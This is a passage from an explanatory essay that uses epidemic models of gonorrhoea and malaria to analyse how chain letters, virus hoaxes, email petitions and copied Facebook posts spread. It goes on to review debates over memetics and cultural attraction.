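Here β is the probability that an infected person infects a given partner, c is the number of new partners a person has per year (not the c of the malaria formula), and D is the number of years the infection remains transmissible. Qu and Ashwath nevertheless put heterosexual transmission in the same mathematical class as transmission by mosquitoes, because the infection alternates between men and women much as malaria alternates between people and mosquitoes.

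Crowding matters less for sexually transmitted infections than for many others. *Sexually transmitted infections in polygamous mating systems* observes that the number of sexual contacts usually doesn't depend on population size. A typical sexually transmitted infection therefore has no population density below which it dies out.

Suppose that β = 0.2, that people have four new partners a year on average, and that an infection lasts half a year. Then R₀ = 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.4. On average, each infected person has two new partners while infectious and infects 0.4 people, so the infection should die out quickly.

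People differ greatly in how many sexual partners they have. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (2007) recounts that a model that treated everyone alike failed to match the pattern of gonorrhoea in the United States. Herbert Hethcote and James Yorke then divided the population into a sexually very active *core group* and everyone else, and the epidemic grew much faster in their model.

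To allow for such differences, epidemiologists replace the average number of partners with a larger, effective number:

effective c = mean + variance ÷ mean

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely people differ. If the mean is 4 and the variance is 32, the effective number of partners is 4 + 32/4 = 12, and R₀ = 0.2 × 12 × 0.5 = 1.2. The infection now persists, although people have no more partners on average than before.

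The correction works because people with more partners are more likely to be infected. Take a population in which eight people out of nine have two new partners a year and the ninth has 20. The mean is 4 and the variance is 32, as above. The very active people account for 20 out of every 36 partnerships, so if partners meet in proportion to how active they are, five in nine new infections occur in this group. An infected person in this group infects two others on average, and any other infected person infects only 0.2. The average across all new cases is therefore (5 × 2 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 9 = 1.2.

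If the very active people cut their partners from 20 a year to 10, R₀ would fall to about 0.5. If everybody else went from two partners a year to one, R₀ would rise to nearly 1.5, because the very active would then partner with each other more often. That rise assumes the very active would still find 20 partners a year when most people had become less available, which is doubtful.

The spread of an infection depends on whom people choose as partners as well as how many they have. If the very active people in the example had partners only among themselves, R₀ would be 2 within their group and 0.2 outside it, so the infection would persist among them and die out everywhere else. *The Effect of Assortativity on Mpox Spreading with Two Core Groups* (2025), which models a viral disease that can spread through sexual contact, therefore uses a separate reproduction number for each core group and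 for the general population.

The formula with the variance has been used to study real epidemics. *Estimation of the HIV Basic Reproduction Number in Rural South West Uganda*, a study covering 1991 to 2008, describes it as a common substitute for the plain average. Every quarter, participants reported how many new partners they had had. The variance is hard to estimate from such a survey because it depends heavily on a few people with very high numbers, whom the survey can easily miss.

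Uneven biting has the same effect on malaria as uneven numbers of partners have on gonorrhoea. Smith and colleagues (2007) multiply R₀ by 1 + α, where α is the variance of the biting rates divided by the square of their mean. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 32, α is 2 and R₀ triples, as in the sexual example. The people bitten most often are the most likely to catch malaria and also infect the most mosquitoes. In a small community this effect is partly offset, because many of the later infectious bites go to these same people, who are already infected.

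Differences between people can also end an outbreak sooner when recovery brings immunity. Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, show that new cases can start to decline while many more people are still susceptible than in a model where everyone is identical. The simulated email worms slowed down for a similar reason.

### Do infected people attract more mosquitoes?

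The parasite could also affect the biting rate, which so far has been treated as a fact about mosquitoes. A parasite whose hosts attracted more bites would leave more descendants, so natural selection could favour it. In Dawkins's terms, such a parasite would be a very active replicator, with effects that reach beyond the body it lives in.

In *Malaria Infection Increases Attractiveness of Humans to Mosquitoes*, Lacroix, Mukabana and colleagues (2005) tested this in western Kenya with 12 groups of three children aged three to 15. In each group, one child was uninfected, one carried malaria parasites at a stage that mosquitoes can't pick up, and one carried *gametocytes*, the stage they can. None of the children had symptoms. At sunset each child went to rest or sleep in a separate tent, and a fan drew air from all three tents into a central chamber. The researchers released about 100 uninfected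 mosquitoes there and gave them 30 minutes to fly towards the smell they preferred. Traps caught the mosquitoes before they reached the children.

Some people attract more mosquitoes than others whether or not they are infected, so they may catch malaria more often. To test whether infection itself attracts mosquitoes, the researchers treated the infected children with an antimalarial drug and tested all the groups again two weeks later.

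| Child's condition at the first test | Mosquitoes attracted before treatment | Mosquitoes attracted after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Infected, no gametocytes | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Infected, with gametocytes | 10.2 | 4.4 |

The gametocyte carriers attracted about twice as many mosquitoes as the other children, but this difference disappeared once the parasites were gone. The drug itself probably did not cause the change, because the other infected children had also taken it and attracted about as many mosquitoes as before.

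The evidence is still fairly thin. There were only 12 groups, and about four-fifths of the mosquitoes did not fly to anyone. The main statistical tests gave p-values between 0.039 and 0.052, around the usual cut-off of 0.05. After treatment, the former carriers attracted the fewest mosquitoes, which the researchers had not expected and could not satisfactorily explain.

Later studies of people mostly support this finding. *Anopheles darlingi (Diptera: Culicidae) displays increased attractiveness to infected individuals* reports that a different mosquito had a similar preference for carriers of a different malaria parasite. That preference also disappeared after treatment, but the experiment had no uninfected group. *The Potential Use of Volatile Biomarkers for Malaria Diagnosis* describes a possible mechanism. Infected children in Kenya gave off more of several aldehydes, scented compounds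 that mosquitoes detect with their antennae. A review, *Variability in human attractiveness to mosquitoes*, describes the evidence that gametocyte carriers attract more mosquitoes as strong.

Results from birds, which have malaria parasites of their own, are more mixed. In *Both infected and uninfected mosquitoes are attracted toward malaria infected birds* (2013), Cornet, Nicot and colleagues let mosquitoes choose between an infected and an uninfected bird, then identified their choice from the DNA in the blood they had drunk. Both infected and uninfected mosquitoes preferred the infected bird. The infected mosquitoes' preference doesn't obviously help the parasite, which would do better if an infectious mosquito bit a healthy bird. A later study, *Experiment in semi-natural conditions did not confirm the influence of malaria infection*, found no such effect of infection on the birds' attractiveness.

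### Do infected mosquitoes behave differently?

A parasite could also gain from changes in the mosquito. Feeding is dangerous for a mosquito, since the victim may kill it. The parasites would benefit from a mosquito that took few risks while they were immature, then bit often once they were ready to infect somebody.

Cator, George and colleagues (2013), in *'Manipulation' without the parasite*, found this pattern in laboratory mosquitoes infected with a rodent malaria parasite. They fed some mosquitoes on infected mice and others on healthy mice. For a long-range test, they released groups of 30 into a five-metre enclosure with Cator at the far end and recorded how many approached her within an hour. For a short-range test, they released one mosquito at a time into a tube that led to her hand. Across 898 mosquitoes at long range and 438 at short range, those that had drunk infected blood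 were less likely than the others to approach while the parasites were immature, and more likely once the parasites were infectious. Their smell organs also became less sensitive, then more sensitive, to a substance in host odour.

This behavior suggests that the parasite is manipulating the mosquito, but two further results make that less clear. Mosquitoes that had drunk infected blood but had no visible parasites when dissected behaved like the infected ones. A microscope can miss a light infection, so the researchers also injected 200,000 dead *E. coli* bacteria into other mosquitoes, which had fed on healthy mice. These mosquitoes had no malaria, yet they too became more likely to approach a person in the later test period, while untouched mosquitoes became less likely to.

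The altered behaviour may therefore be part of a mosquito's general response to infection. It would still help malaria to spread, but the parasites need not have evolved to cause it. Cator and colleagues leave open the possibility that the parasites exploit the immune response. The wound from the injection may also account for part of the effect, because mosquitoes given dead bacteria did not differ significantly from those given a harmless injection (p = 0.07).

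Even a modest change of this kind could matter, because R₀ depends strongly on whether mosquitoes survive until they are infectious. Cator and colleagues cite a calculation in which reducing deaths from feeding during the immature stage by 20 per cent increases the force of infection by 60 per cent.

Researchers haven't settled the question since. According to the review *Differential attraction in mosquito–human interactions and implications for disease control*, some studies find changes in infected mosquitoes and others find none. Most of the studies have paired mosquitoes and parasites that don't live together in nature, so they could miss effects that evolved between particular species. *Avian malaria and the overlooked metabolic pathways underlying mosquito–Plasmodium interactions*, from 2025, still uses the phrase "purported manipulation" and describes its mechanism as largely unexplored.

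An infection that spreads by sex would likewise benefit from a host that keeps mating. Sick animals often become sluggish, which would reduce c in the formula βcD. Adamo and colleagues (2014) reported on a virus that kept infected crickets mating. This would clearly help a virus that passes between mating partners, but the virus may not have evolved to have this effect. Such infections can also leave crickets sluggish. *Active and Covert Infections of Cricket Iridovirus and Acheta domesticus Densovirus* describes a farmed colony of another cricket species in which the insects were sluggish and produced fewer offspring. A cricket iridovirus was the likely cause of disease.

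### What a mosquito can't do

Biologists say that malaria parasites replicate, even though the parasites depend on mosquitoes for transport. They say the same of HIV, which needs its host's cells to copy itself and its host's behaviour to spread. So something can replicate even if it needs a carrier. The carrier's behaviour doesn't have to change to suit the pathogen either, since malaria would still spread if infected mosquitoes behaved just as they did before infection.

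A female mosquito bites because she needs blood to produce eggs. Unlike a human helper, she can't understand a request to carry parasites or a reason to do it, so she can't refuse. An infection may still influence her by making a person smell more attractive to her or by changing how sensitive she is to the smell.

People who pass on gonorrhoea are helpers, but they have sex for their own reasons and may not know they are infected. If they find out, they can get treatment, which shortens D, or use condoms, which lowers β. The formulas for R₀ treat biting as a fixed rate, which is reasonable for insects but much less reasonable for people who know what they would be passing on. Anyone who applies parasitology to chatbots and their users has to allow for this difference. The difference is even larger for a chain letter, because its reader has to understand the request before copying the letter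 and can choose to throw it away instead.

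## Chain letters, hoax warnings and posts that ask to be copied

A chain letter is a text that asks its readers to copy it and send the copies to other people. The readers do all four jobs of replication. They make the copies, deliver them, pay for the paper and stamps, and start the next round by reading what arrives. This can take more work than spreading ILOVEYOU, which needed a double-click from somebody who didn't know what it would do. Someone who passes on a chain letter may spend an hour at a photocopier and buy 20 stamps, knowing exactly what they are doing.

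People have copied chain letters in huge numbers. VanArsdale (1998) estimates in *Chain Letter Evolution* that American adults received more than 2.2 billion "luck" letters, which promise good fortune to anyone who copies them, between 1970 and 2000. The figure is very rough because he assumed 12 letters per adult, based on one source and a few inquiries. His collection of more than 900 dated chain letters is much better evidence.

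### The parts of a letter

Goodenough and Dawkins (1994), in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, published a luck letter that Goodenough had received in Vermont that March. The Paper Chain Letter Archive's *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994) reproduces the text, which ends with the name of St Jude. For a letter like this one,

R = new recipients per reader who complies × share of recipients who comply

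Each part of the letter can affect one of these factors:

| Part | In the St Jude letter | What it can do for R |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to copy | Send copies to friends, associates and people who need luck | Few readers would think of copying the page otherwise |
| Number of copies | 20 | Sets the first factor, so R passes 1 if more than 5% comply |
| Deadline | 96 hours | Fewer readers put the letter aside and forget it |
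| Reward | Good luck within four days | More readers comply |
| Threat | Stories of death and lost jobs | Some readers comply who don't believe in the reward but would rather not take the risk |
| Testimonials | Named people who copied the letter or failed to | Make the reward and the threat seem real |
| "Send no money" | Appears more than once | Fewer readers mistake the letter for a money-making scheme and throw it away |

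Asking for more copies doesn't always raise R, because the extra work puts some people off. With five copies, one reader in five has to comply to keep the letter going, and with 20 copies only one in 20. VanArsdale found that one successful demand for 24 copies began as a mistake, since the earlier letter had asked for five copies within 24 hours.

The deadline also affects how fast the letter travels. Some recipients added the date to a growing list on the letter, and one copy had 72 dates from August 1979 to December 1980, about a week apart on average. That interval is consistent with the letter spending four days with each recipient and three in the mail.

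A deadline could backfire if people who missed it decided that it was too late to bother. One testimonial addresses this case. Carl Dobbit, an office employee, forgot the letter and lost his job, then found the letter again, mailed 20 copies and got a better job. In another, a woman in California received a copy that was "faded and hardly readable" and put off retyping it. She had expensive car trouble until she typed it, and then she got a new car. This story may prompt a reader with a bad photocopy to retype it, which someone has to do after 15 or so rounds of photocopying for the chain to continue. Whoever wrote the story may not have planned this effect.

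### Warnings about viruses that didn't exist

Virus hoaxes had many of the same parts, but they appealed to the reader's wish to protect other people. In late 1994, people began to forward a warning about an email with the subject "Good Times". Opening the email would supedly erase the reader's hard disk, so readers were told to delete it unopened and tell all their friends. There was no such virus, only the warning, and with the mail programs of the time, reading a plain text message couldn't start a program.

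Anyone who followed the St Jude letter's instructions had to mail 20 copies, each with its own stamp. By email, warning 50 people took about as long as warning one, so a hoax, like an email worm, could keep spreading even if only a few recipients in a hundred believed it and passed it on.

The jdbgmgr.exe hoax of 2002 also got readers to interfere with their own computers. It described a virus that antivirus programs supposedly couldn't detect, hidden in a file of that name with a teddy bear icon. Readers were supposed to find the file, delete it and alert everyone in their address book. The file was a harmless part of Windows that helped programmers test Java software, and most people who deleted it noticed no difference.

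This hoax was persuasive partly because readers could check it. When they searched for the file, they found it, with its bear icon, because it came with Windows. An antivirus scan that found nothing also fitted the story. Readers then deleted the file and wrote to everyone they knew, doing by hand much of what ILOVEYOU's script had done. The message contained no code, so a mail filter that looked for malicious code could not catch it.

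Even a true appeal can become false while people are still copying it. In 1989 an appeal went out for get-well cards for Craig Shergold, a dying child, to break a world record. By December 1990 he had received 33 million cards. He recovered, but according to VanArsdale people went on to send hundreds of millions, despite efforts to stop the appeal.

### A family tree from 33 letters

Chain letters change as people copy them, and later copies inherit the changes. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, used these changes to work out how 33 letters were related. Bennett had collected the letters, which average about 2,000 characters, between 1980 and 1995. They belong to the same family as the St Jude letter, but they have 15 different titles and name 25 different people as the original author.

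Most of the changes probably arose when somebody retyped a photocopy that had become too faint to read. In one group of letters "six days" became "51 days", very likely because the x had faded and a typist read "si" as "51".

The researchers measured how closely two letters were related with a compression program, which makes files smaller by finding repetition. Two similar letters take up less space if the program compresses them together than if it compresses them separately. With all sizes measured after compression,

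relatedness = (size of A + size of B − size of A and B together) ÷ size of A and B together

Two letters that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,250 bytes together score (2,000 − 1,250) ÷ 1,250 = 0.6. Identical letters score 1 and unrelated ones 0. A standard method from genetics, which lines up matching passages in order, had worked poorly on two letters in which sentences had changed places. It also grouped three short letters together, apparently because short texts have less room for differences.

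In the finished tree, letters with the same distinctive change nearly always shared a branch, although nobody had told the program which changes mattered. In most of the older letters, General Welch "lost his life" but received some money "before his death". In later letters, Gene Welch "lost his wife", and the money came "before her death". The passages needed to keep a chain going didn't change, while unfamiliar names changed most, since a typist can't tell when one is wrong. One letter had details from two separate branches, so somebody had probably combined two letters.

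Most of the 33 letters had no recorded date, and the researchers had to decide where the tree began. VanArsdale, who has 181 letters of this type, finds their tree impressively accurate but disputes one branch. On the tree, the title "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic" descends from "With love all things are possible". He found a nearly identical letter with no title that was circulating when both titles appeared, so people probably added each title separately. The compression method would also treat the first title as a bigger change because it is longer.

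A larger study supports the general view that chain letters descend from earlier ones. In *The structure and evolution of story networks*, Karsdorp and van den Bosch (2016) linked 554 luck letters from VanArsdale's archive by how similar their vocabulary was. New versions tended to come from recent ones, as expected if people copy the letter they have just received.

### How a new version takes over

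Some early charity letters had a stopping rule. Each sender added one to a number at the top, and when the number reached a set maximum, the reader was to give money but make no more copies. VanArsdale found that after a few years, the only copies still circulating were usually those on which somebody had raised the maximum. A letter that collected used stamps for a children's ward in Australia had reached number 173 of 180 in 1900, and ten years later a copy was at 375 of 480.

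A much smaller advantage can be enough. Suppose that five readers in 100 comply with a letter that asks for 20 copies, so R is 1. If new wording persuades one more reader in 100, R rises to 1.2, and if each generation takes a week, the number of letters with the new wording doubles in about 27 days. Meanwhile the old version loses readers, because somebody who has just mailed 20 copies of one letter will probably throw away the next. If the old version loses one complying reader in ten, its numbers halve about every 46 days.

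VanArsdale used this example to explain how one version of a real chain letter replaced the others. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending "It Works" to a luck letter, and every letter of the main type that he has found from after 1983 descends from that one. But the postscript also repeated the instruction not to send money, which may have kept people from discarding the letter. The rest of the letter was copied along with the postscript, whether or not it helped, so a letter's success doesn't prove that any one phrase caused it.

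### Long, thin petitions

Email petitions are easier to trace because each signer adds a name before forwarding the message, so every copy lists the people it has passed through. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, collected 637 copies of a petition against the coming war in Iraq from public mailing-list archives. Where two lists began with the same names and then differed, the chain had branched. Some signers had moved or deleted names, so the researchers kept the links that appeared in the most copies and removed 483 of the 19,784 links to get a tree.

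The result was very long and thin. Of the 18,119 signers, half were at least 288 steps from the start, and 94 per cent had exactly one successor. At most 82 people were the same number of steps from the start.

A simple simulation produced a very different pattern. The researchers used a real network of 4.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal and assumed that 65 per cent of recipients ignored the petition, while the rest immediately forwarded it to all their contacts. In the simulation, the typical signer was only five steps from the start, and thousands of people were at that same distance.

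Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's explanation is that people respond at different times and often reply to everyone who received the same email. If five friends sign a petition at once, they produce five short lists. If they sign in turn and each adds to the longest list so far, all five names end up on one list. In simulations where about 95 per cent of those who passed the petition on replied to the group instead of writing to new people, the trees resembled the real one, although very few grew as large.

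Golub and Jackson (2010) obtained a similar shape without either habit. In their model, each signer writes to 30 new people, each of whom has a chance just under one in 30 of signing and forwarding the petition. R is therefore 2,441/2,442, or about 0.9996. To imitate how investigators find petitions, they picked about 70 signers at random from each simulated tree, reconstructed only the chains leading to them, and discarded the result unless it was about as large as a real tree. The 10,000 trees they kept closely matched the tree of a petition supporting American public broadcasting, which Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had also studied.

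Most chains in such a model fail early. There is a 36 per cent chance that all 30 people ignore the first email. Because R is so close to 1, a chain that reaches thousands of people usually does so by staying narrow for hundreds of generations. It looks even narrower afterwards, because a signer with three successors will appear to have had one if copies were found from only one of those branches. Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010) therefore describes the petitions as possible rare survivors.

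Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had also discarded simulated trees that stayed too small, so that step alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In their simple model, the petition spread too easily. Even when each forwarder wrote to only four or five contacts, R would have been about 1.4 to 1.75 before allowing for people who received it twice, and the trees were still thousands of people wide. Emails with times and lists of recipients could show whether signers replied to groups, but the researchers had hardly any, and the shape of a tree isn't enough to tell.

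Golub and Jackson's model treats everyone as equally likely to forward a message, which is probably too simple. *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) reports that a model of this kind fitted the overall sizes of the chains in viral-message campaigns, but not the forwarding patterns within them. When senders were active, the people who forwarded the message after them tended to be active too, and people further along a chain were more likely to pass the message on. Perhaps such messages gradually reach people who like forwarding them.

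### What requests to repost did on Facebook

The largest of these studies, *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014), traced 4,087 families of Facebook posts, with over 460 million copies, up to October 2011. Facebook didn't yet have a button for sharing a post, so users copied and pasted the text. Until April 2009, a 160-character limit left little room for both a message and a request to copy it.

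One post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. Users copied that version over 470,000 times. Across all versions of the post, about 11 per cent of copies contained a new change, and later copies inherited many of these changes. For example, when somebody changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", the new wording persisted in copies descended from that one.

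The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", so they could compare different requests within the same family but couldn't measure how much a request helps compared with no request. Versions with the phrase "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many copies on average as versions without it. For "please post this as", the ratio was 2.59. Versions with a challenge of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will" averaged about 11 copies, compared with seven overall. The challenge appeared in 144 families, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had already used it in another post or had a friend who had.

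Wording therefore seems to matter, but these ratios may exaggerate how much. The researchers listed the phrases with the highest ratios, some of which may have ranked high by luck, and users didn't choose their wording at random. Adamic and colleagues could largely reproduce the differences in popularity between versions with a model in which every copy was equally likely to lead to another, whatever its wording. A version that gets ahead early has more copies for people to see, so it tends to stay ahead.

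Wording also affected who copied the post. The researchers placed users who had stated their politics on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Those who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87. Someone rewrote it to say that no one should die because the government is involved with health care, and the people who posted that version averaged +0.88.

Nobody can tell from these copies why a particular person complied. A user who posted the health-care text may have agreed with it or wanted to support the friend who had posted it. Someone who mailed 20 luck letters may have feared the threat or found the letter funny. Many older luck letters included a list of previous senders, and VanArsdale suggests that some people passed the letters on to show friends that somebody important had written to them.

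## Whether ideas replicate by getting people to copy them

Unlike chain letters, most ideas don't come with an instruction to copy them, but people still pass on tunes, jokes, recipes and religions. *Memetics* is the attempt to explain how they spread by treating them as replicators comparable to genes. Some critics say that people rarely copy ideas, and instead rebuild them from hints and what they already know. Others object that people choose what to pass on, so saying that an idea "gets people to copy it" is only a figure of speech.

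### What memeticists claim

*The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976) lists tunes, catchphrases, clothing fashions and ways of building arches as examples of memes. Dawkins was dissatisfied with biologists who explained customs by how they had helped people survive and reproduce. He argued that a custom may instead have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

One of Dawkins's examples is celibacy. A gene that made people celibate would normally die out. But Dawkins supposes, for the sake of argument, that married priests have less influence over their flocks because their families take up so much of their time. Celibate priests would then pass on their way of life to more boys than married priests, and celibacy could persist even though none of them had children. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defended memetics at length in *The Meme Machine* (1999), made a similar point about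 birth control in the Times Higher Education Supplement (1999). She argued that a woman with few children has more time to spread her ideas, including the idea of having a small family.

The central claim is that an idea can spread because of what people do once they hold it, whether or not it benefits them. In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) sees no necessary connection between how well a meme replicates and how much good it does us. He still expects the two to go together usually, since people who were no better than chance at choosing helpful ideas would not survive. He thinks memetics becomes interesting only when it explains the exceptions.

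Some of these exceptions are ideas that people find hard to give up. For example, someone who believes in a conspiracy can take the lack of evidence as a sign of how powerful the conspirators are. Dawkins argued that faith works in a similar way, because people who admire belief without evidence have less reason to look for any. Douglas Hofstadter's column on "viral sentences" in *Scientific American* (1983) covered much simpler cases. *The Power of the Meme Meme* (Blackmore, 1997) recounts that Hofstadter's readers suggested sentences ranging from "Copy me!" to versions that added a curse or the promise of three wishes.

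Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, wrote that a virus needs an environment that copies information accurately and follows the instructions in it. Cells and computers do both very well. Human minds are less reliable, but he thought they were good enough. Children learn local accents closely enough for listeners to tell where they come from, and most people follow their parents' religion.

Dawkins made an exception for science. He wrote that computer viruses spread only because they contain an instruction to spread, whereas useful programs spread because people evaluate and recommend them. He grouped scientific ideas with the useful programs. So even on his account, we can't tell why people passed an idea on just from the fact that it spread.

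### Copying or rebuilding

Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about how accurately people copy ideas, because a scientist who hears an idea usually changes it a little before passing it on. Dawkins therefore defined the meme as the part of an idea that everyone who understands it has in common. Two biologists can then share the meme of Darwin's theory even if they would explain it quite differently.

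In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that one thing can cause another very similar thing without the second being a replica of the first. Replication also requires that the second get the features they share from the first. Contagious laughter doesn't meet this condition. One person's laugh sets off a similar laugh in someone else, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

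Sperber contrasts two chains of drawings. The first starts with a meaningless squiggle, which one person draws from memory and shows to the next, who does the same. Errors build up, and after ten people the drawing may look little like the original. The second chain starts with a five-pointed star. People recognise the figure, remember that it was a star and draw one. If somebody draws a crooked arm, the next person will probably straighten it, so the tenth star may be as good as the first.

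The star therefore lasts longer than the squiggle even though people copy less of it. Each person mainly uses the drawing to identify which familiar figure to produce, and supplies the rest from their own knowledge. This undermines a common argument for memes, that traditions couldn't be so stable unless people copied them accurately. Sperber objects that this argument treats what needs explaining as the explanation.

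A memeticist could reply that people must have learned the star shape somewhere, presumably from earlier examples. That may well be true, but then the latest drawing gets most of its features from stars its maker saw years ago rather than from the previous drawings in the chain.

Sperber and others developed this objection into a theory of *cultural attraction*. When people rebuild an idea, their changes tend towards versions that are easier to remember, understand or believe. These versions are called *attractors*.

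Suppose a story has a happy version and a sad one, and everyone who hears it tells it to exactly one other person. Nine out of ten people who hear the happy version repeat it as they heard it, and the tenth makes it sad. Four in ten people who hear the sad version give it a happy ending, and the rest repeat it unchanged. If every telling is sad at first, 40 per cent are happy after one round, 60 per cent after two and 70 per cent after three. The share eventually settles at 80 per cent, whether the tellings are all sad or all happy at first.

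When people retell the happy and sad versions of a story equally often, the happy version can still become more common because people change sad endings into happy ones more readily than the reverse. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, therefore treat replication as a special case within a broader group of models. All these models describe how common different versions of something are over time, but successful versions spread by being copied in only some of them.

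Some memes pass Sperber's test. The typists who reproduced the mistaken "51 days" in luck letters had no reason to write "51" except that it was on the page. Dawkins gives another example in Time's *The Selfish Meme*. He once amused his colleagues by imitating a pupil's odd gesture. A philosopher among them recognised it as Wittgenstein's and correctly guessed the pupil's surname, because her parents were both philosophers and devoted followers of Wittgenstein. The gesture was unusual enough that she had probably picked it up from them.

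### Can culture evolve without accurate copying?

Henrich and Boyd (2002) argue in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that populations can preserve and improve ideas even when individuals copy them badly. If they are right, Sperber's objection matters less. Critics say that ideas have no sharp boundaries, that people transmit them inaccurately and that each person reconstructs them. They conclude that replicator models are inappropriate, and that learning selectively from others can't explain stable traditions or gradual improvement. Henrich and Boyd reply with mathematical models in which these conclusions don't follow.

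One of their models, which Gabora (2011) outlines, represents a belief as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, a person believes that the moon has emotions, and at 1, that it is only a rock. Beliefs in between are possible but hard to make sense of, so people who hear a muddled account usually end up close to one extreme. The population then behaves much as if there were just two beliefs for people to copy. Strong attractors can therefore make a simple replicator model a good approximation, although they had seemed to be a problem for such models. This requires more than one attractor, because if everyone ends up with the same belief whatever they hear, there are no lasting differences for selection to act on.

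A population can also preserve a tradition more accurately than its individual members copy it, if people learn from several others. Suppose that everyone in a village ties a knot in one of two ways and that learners misread what they see 20 per cent of the time. If each learner watches one person, the share who use the original knot falls from 100 per cent to 80, then 68, then 61, and approaches 50. If each learner instead watches five people and uses whichever knot they seem to have seen more often, the share settles at about 85 per cent. Learners still misread individual knots just as often, but many of their mistakes cancel out.

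This helps people who study cultural evolution more than it helps memeticists. Henrich and Boyd state in their article's subtitle that cultural evolution "does not require replication of representations". If the knot survives because learners compare five people, the next knot has no single parent.

In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) argue that the two camps differ mainly in focus. In their view, whether people preserve an idea or reconstruct it is a question for experiments, and the answer may depend on the subject and the level of detail studied. A fairy tale, for example, can keep its plot for centuries while each teller chooses new words, so whether a researcher finds faithful transmission depends on whether they study the plot or the wording.

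Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, thinks that this understates the disagreement. People acquire much of their culture by arguing, talking and deciding whom to trust, and they can do all of these without aiming to copy anything accurately. If I persuade you that a bridge is unsafe, you may remember the conclusion and forget every word I used.

Acerbi returned to the question with Mathieu Charbonneau, Helena Miton and Thom Scott-Phillips in *Culture without copying or selection* (2021). In their simulations, a tradition could become and stay stable through attraction alone, even when nobody copied accurately and no version had more descendants than another. Accurate copying and attraction could also work together. These results make it harder to infer replication just because many people do or believe the same thing, although the two processes can leave different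 patterns in the historical record. Because these are simulations, they don't show how much of real culture attraction accounts for.

### Do ideas explain anything that people's choices don't?

Even when people copy an idea accurately, we still have to explain why they copy it. Memeticists often write as if ideas had aims. Gleick's *The Evolution of the Meme* quotes Hofstadter, who pictured memes as sparks leaping between brains and "screaming 'Me, me!'" Dawkins warned that such aims are only a metaphor. When biologists say that genes try to spread, they mean that the genes we find today are mostly those whose effects helped them spread, and Dawkins wanted to talk about memes in the same way.

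Without the metaphor, memetics may seem empty. Dennett admits that, from the meme's point of view, it is practically a tautology to say that an idea spread because it was a good replicator. *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that memetics is circular because it has no theory of why people adopt some memes and not others. Biologists avoid this problem by explaining what makes an animal fit in a particular environment. For instance, before counting which hares survive, they can say that white fur hides a hare in snow.

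Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, objects that memeticists take the comparison with genes too literally when they treat all cultural transmission as ultimately serving memes and not people. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, complains that Dawkins plays down truth and logic as reasons theories survive, and makes people seem helpless against infection. Percival argues that the supposed symptoms of infection are either virtues or fairly weak protection against criticism.

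Dawkins ends *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that we alone can rebel against our genes and memes, because we can foresee the consequences of what we do. Dennett replies that there is no "we" separate from the memes, because the ideas of truth and goodness we use to judge other ideas are themselves memes and help make us who we are. If he is right, "she chose to pass the idea on" and "her ideas led her to pass it on" can both describe the same event.

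### A duty to convert others

Suppose a woman knocks on a stranger's door because her religion teaches its followers to convert other people. She believes the stranger will go to hell unless he converts, and she wants to save him. These reasons explain why she is there, and saying that the religion is using her to replicate adds nothing to the explanation.

Belief in this duty can become common without anyone comparing versions of the religion and preferring the one that includes it. Suppose the religion has two versions, identical except that only one includes the duty, and each starts with 1,000 followers. Children follow their parents' version and exactly replace them in number. In each generation, followers who accept the duty also make one convert for every ten of themselves, and the converts accept the duty too. After 20 generations, the version with the duty has about 6,700 followers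 and the other has 1,000, so 87 per cent of all followers accept the duty.

Now suppose that converts accept everything except the duty. The original 1,000 and their descendants still make 100 converts in each generation, so after 20 generations the religion has 4,000 followers. Only 1,000 of them accept the duty, so its share has fallen from a half to a quarter. The duty led to 2,000 conversions but became less common because the new followers didn't inherit it.

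So the memetic explanation adds something, although people make every choice. The woman's reasons explain her visit, and the history of earlier visits may explain why she grew up among people who had those reasons. But she could still decide that it is wrong to press her religion on strangers, which would end her part in the process.

It would be hard to show that the duty actually became common this way, because religions with and without it also differ in birth rates, wealth and support from rulers. Church leaders may also have introduced the duty to gain followers, in which case their planning explains part of its success. Dawkins considered whether priests had deliberately devised the threat of hell and doubted that they had been clever enough, but he gave no evidence.

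A religion can last without a duty to convert others. Most Jewish communities don't seek converts, yet Dawkins pointed out that Jewish religious laws have survived for thousands of years, which he attributed mainly to written records. He also observed that most people take their religion from their parents. If so, a duty to convert strangers affects only the rest. That duty may matter a great deal when a religion is new but very little once whole countries follow it.

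### What a memetic explanation needs

A defensible memetic explanation has to name a feature of an idea, measure how much that feature changes the number of people who pass the idea on, and show that new holders get the feature from earlier ones. Naming the feature before counting the copies avoids the circularity, and checking where new holders got it answers Sperber's objection.

When people copy several features of an idea together, it is harder to tell which one affects how often the idea is copied. Dennett thinks, for example, that a ceremonial march by Arthur Sullivan would be very popular at weddings if people didn't immediately remember its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner". Someone who studied only the music would not see why so few couples chose it. The best way to separate the effects is to change one feature and give the two versions to similar people at random, which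 wasn't possible in the study of copied Facebook posts.

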